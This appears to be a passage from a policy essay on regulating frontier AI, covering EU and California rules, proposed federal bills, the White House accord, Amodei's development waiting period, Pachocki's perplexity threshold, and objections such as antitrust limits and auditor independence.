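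The European rules go further. A developer that signs the EU's code of practice agrees to bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find suitable evaluators. The code is voluntary, but the underlying duties are mandatory, with a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's October 2026 revenue rate, 3% of a full year's revenue would be about $2.4 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

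Two California bills from 2025 addressed AI auditors. AB 1405 proposed a public register of auditors, through which people could also report misconduct. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. That defence would have given developers a strong reason to get tested, but also a reason to look for the least demanding certifier. By contrast, Amodei's November proposals would keep companies liable for harm even when they follow the new rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

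Congress hasn't passed a comparable federal law. In July 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers independent evaluation and reporting (*Congress moves at tech pace*). The bill would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, evaluators from a Commerce Department registry could examine developers and would have to report an imminent threat within 72 hours. Only a federal judge in Washington could then block the model, and only over a threat about as severe as the catastrophes that SB 53 covers. The draft would have overridden some state laws.

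thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that these terms fell well short of the strong federal standard that Anthropic says should be the price of overriding state law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company would revise that part. By November, Amodei was asking for a federal minimum that states could exceed. OpenAI's proposal for federal law has a similar imbalance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that it set out the limits on state law much more fully than the measurements, thresholds and assessors on which everything else would depend.

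President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", and it sets up four layers of oversight but leaves the companies to regulate themselves, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. The signatories agreed to independent evaluations, but the accord relies on the companies' word because a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. The White House commitments of 2023 had the same weakness.

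### Buying time

Amodei's proposal would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one, and an agency could extend the wait. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it "limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). Anthropic is trying out its own 14-day version, with an exception for safety research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

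The difference between a 14-day wait and a 60- to 90-day wait is large. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If it finishes one every six weeks and there is no wait, the newest model its researchers can use is never more than 42 days old. With a 14-day wait, that model is between 14 and 56 days old, and most of the time it is still the company's newest. With a 75-day wait, it is between 75 and 117 days old, and there is always at least one newer model that researchers can't use yet.

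Testers would also benefit from the wait, but only if they get the model when it begins. Fourteen days is about 10 working days, half of what the EU's code treats as appropriate for most tests, while 60 to 90 days is 43 to 64 working days. In the earlier example of one-hour trials run 20 at a time, two weeks without a failure would lower the upper bound on the failure rate to about 0.04%, and 60 days would lower it to about 0.01%.

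The wait applies to research inside the company and would not by itself stop a model from being released to customers, so a separate rule would have to protect the time for testing before release. The exception for safety research also needs oversight, because a model that writes better software for safety experiments probably speeds up other experiments too.

Some critics want much stronger measures. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning AI that is too powerful for people to control.

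Pachocki's proposal of November 22 uses a capability threshold instead of a fixed number of days. Developers would agree not to exceed the threshold until they could understand and monitor their models better. For example, they might first need a replacement for today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity.

To calculate a model's log-perplexity, researchers give it a text and record the probability it assigned to each successive piece. They then average the logarithms of these probabilities and reverse the sign, so a lower result is better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69.

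The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports how OpenAI's models scored on the company's own computer code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40%. When OpenAI reached about 0.76, or 47%, its model began to solve open mathematics problems. Pachocki expects further large changes between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

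A threshold has one clear advantage over a waiting period: a developer can continue as soon as it solves the monitoring problem, but can't continue just by waiting. However, Rosario (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* that Pachocki didn't propose a first limit or a starting date. The proposal doesn't restrict anyone until those are set, and no other developer is reported to have agreed to it.

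### Which objections have answers?

Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to voluntary limits. American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise not to build better products could look like one. A safety motive may not make such a promise legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they had to ban competitive bidding because it would lead to unsafe work.

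An open letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) calls for frontier developers to negotiate a shared pace that outsiders can verify. Without an antitrust exemption from Congress, the companies' lawyers might well advise against negotiating. Legislation would largely avoid this problem, since companies may lobby together for a law and must then obey it. Agreeing on how to measure models also carries much less legal risk than agreeing to hold them back.

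Another objection is that rules favour large incumbents. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made this argument after Amodei's November essay, saying that rules written for companies with many lawyers let those companies keep newcomers out. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but start-ups dispute that this spares them, according to Lawfare.

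A test with a fixed price takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A $3 million cybersecurity test would cost 0.6% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and less than 0.004% for Anthropic. A waiting period could instead put more of the burden on the leading companies. Anthropic's trial covers only models that advance the frontier, so if a law did the same, a company catching up would not have to wait.

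Foreign rivals would not have to wait either. Amodei proposes slowing them down too by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cutting off remote access to data centres, and protecting model weights. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists three bills he supports for this purpose. By Epoch AI's measure, the American lead has averaged seven months, so a single delay of two or three months would leave most of it. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, four months, a 90-day delay would use up three quarters of the lead. The delay would rarely set developers back by its full length, because researchers could keep working with older models, but Amodei's proposal depends on how well the export controls work.

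Limits on how developers pay auditors could make the auditors less dependent on them. METR takes donations and accepts no payment from developers, though it does accept free access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's draft bill would allow developers to pay auditors as long as the payment didn't depend on the audit's result. Under either arrangement, a developer could still choose a different auditor next time.

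An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that testing would be more reliable if companies didn't choose and pay their own auditors. Factories there had hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, describes an experiment in which the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. A regulator could assign AI evaluators in the same way, though far fewer people are qualified to test a frontier model than to measure factory emissions.

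The hardest objection is that developers will aim at whatever the tests measure. Keeping questions secret and changing them regularly helps, and embedded evaluators could look for imitations of a test in the training data. A limit on perplexity would create the opposite problem, because a developer close to the limit would want a worse score. It could get one by choosing a text that its model predicts badly, so an outsider would have to hold the text. Even then, as Pachocki acknowledges, a model can become more capable without its perplexity changing, for instance by reasoning in writing before it answers. Such a limit would also have missed the settings change that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.
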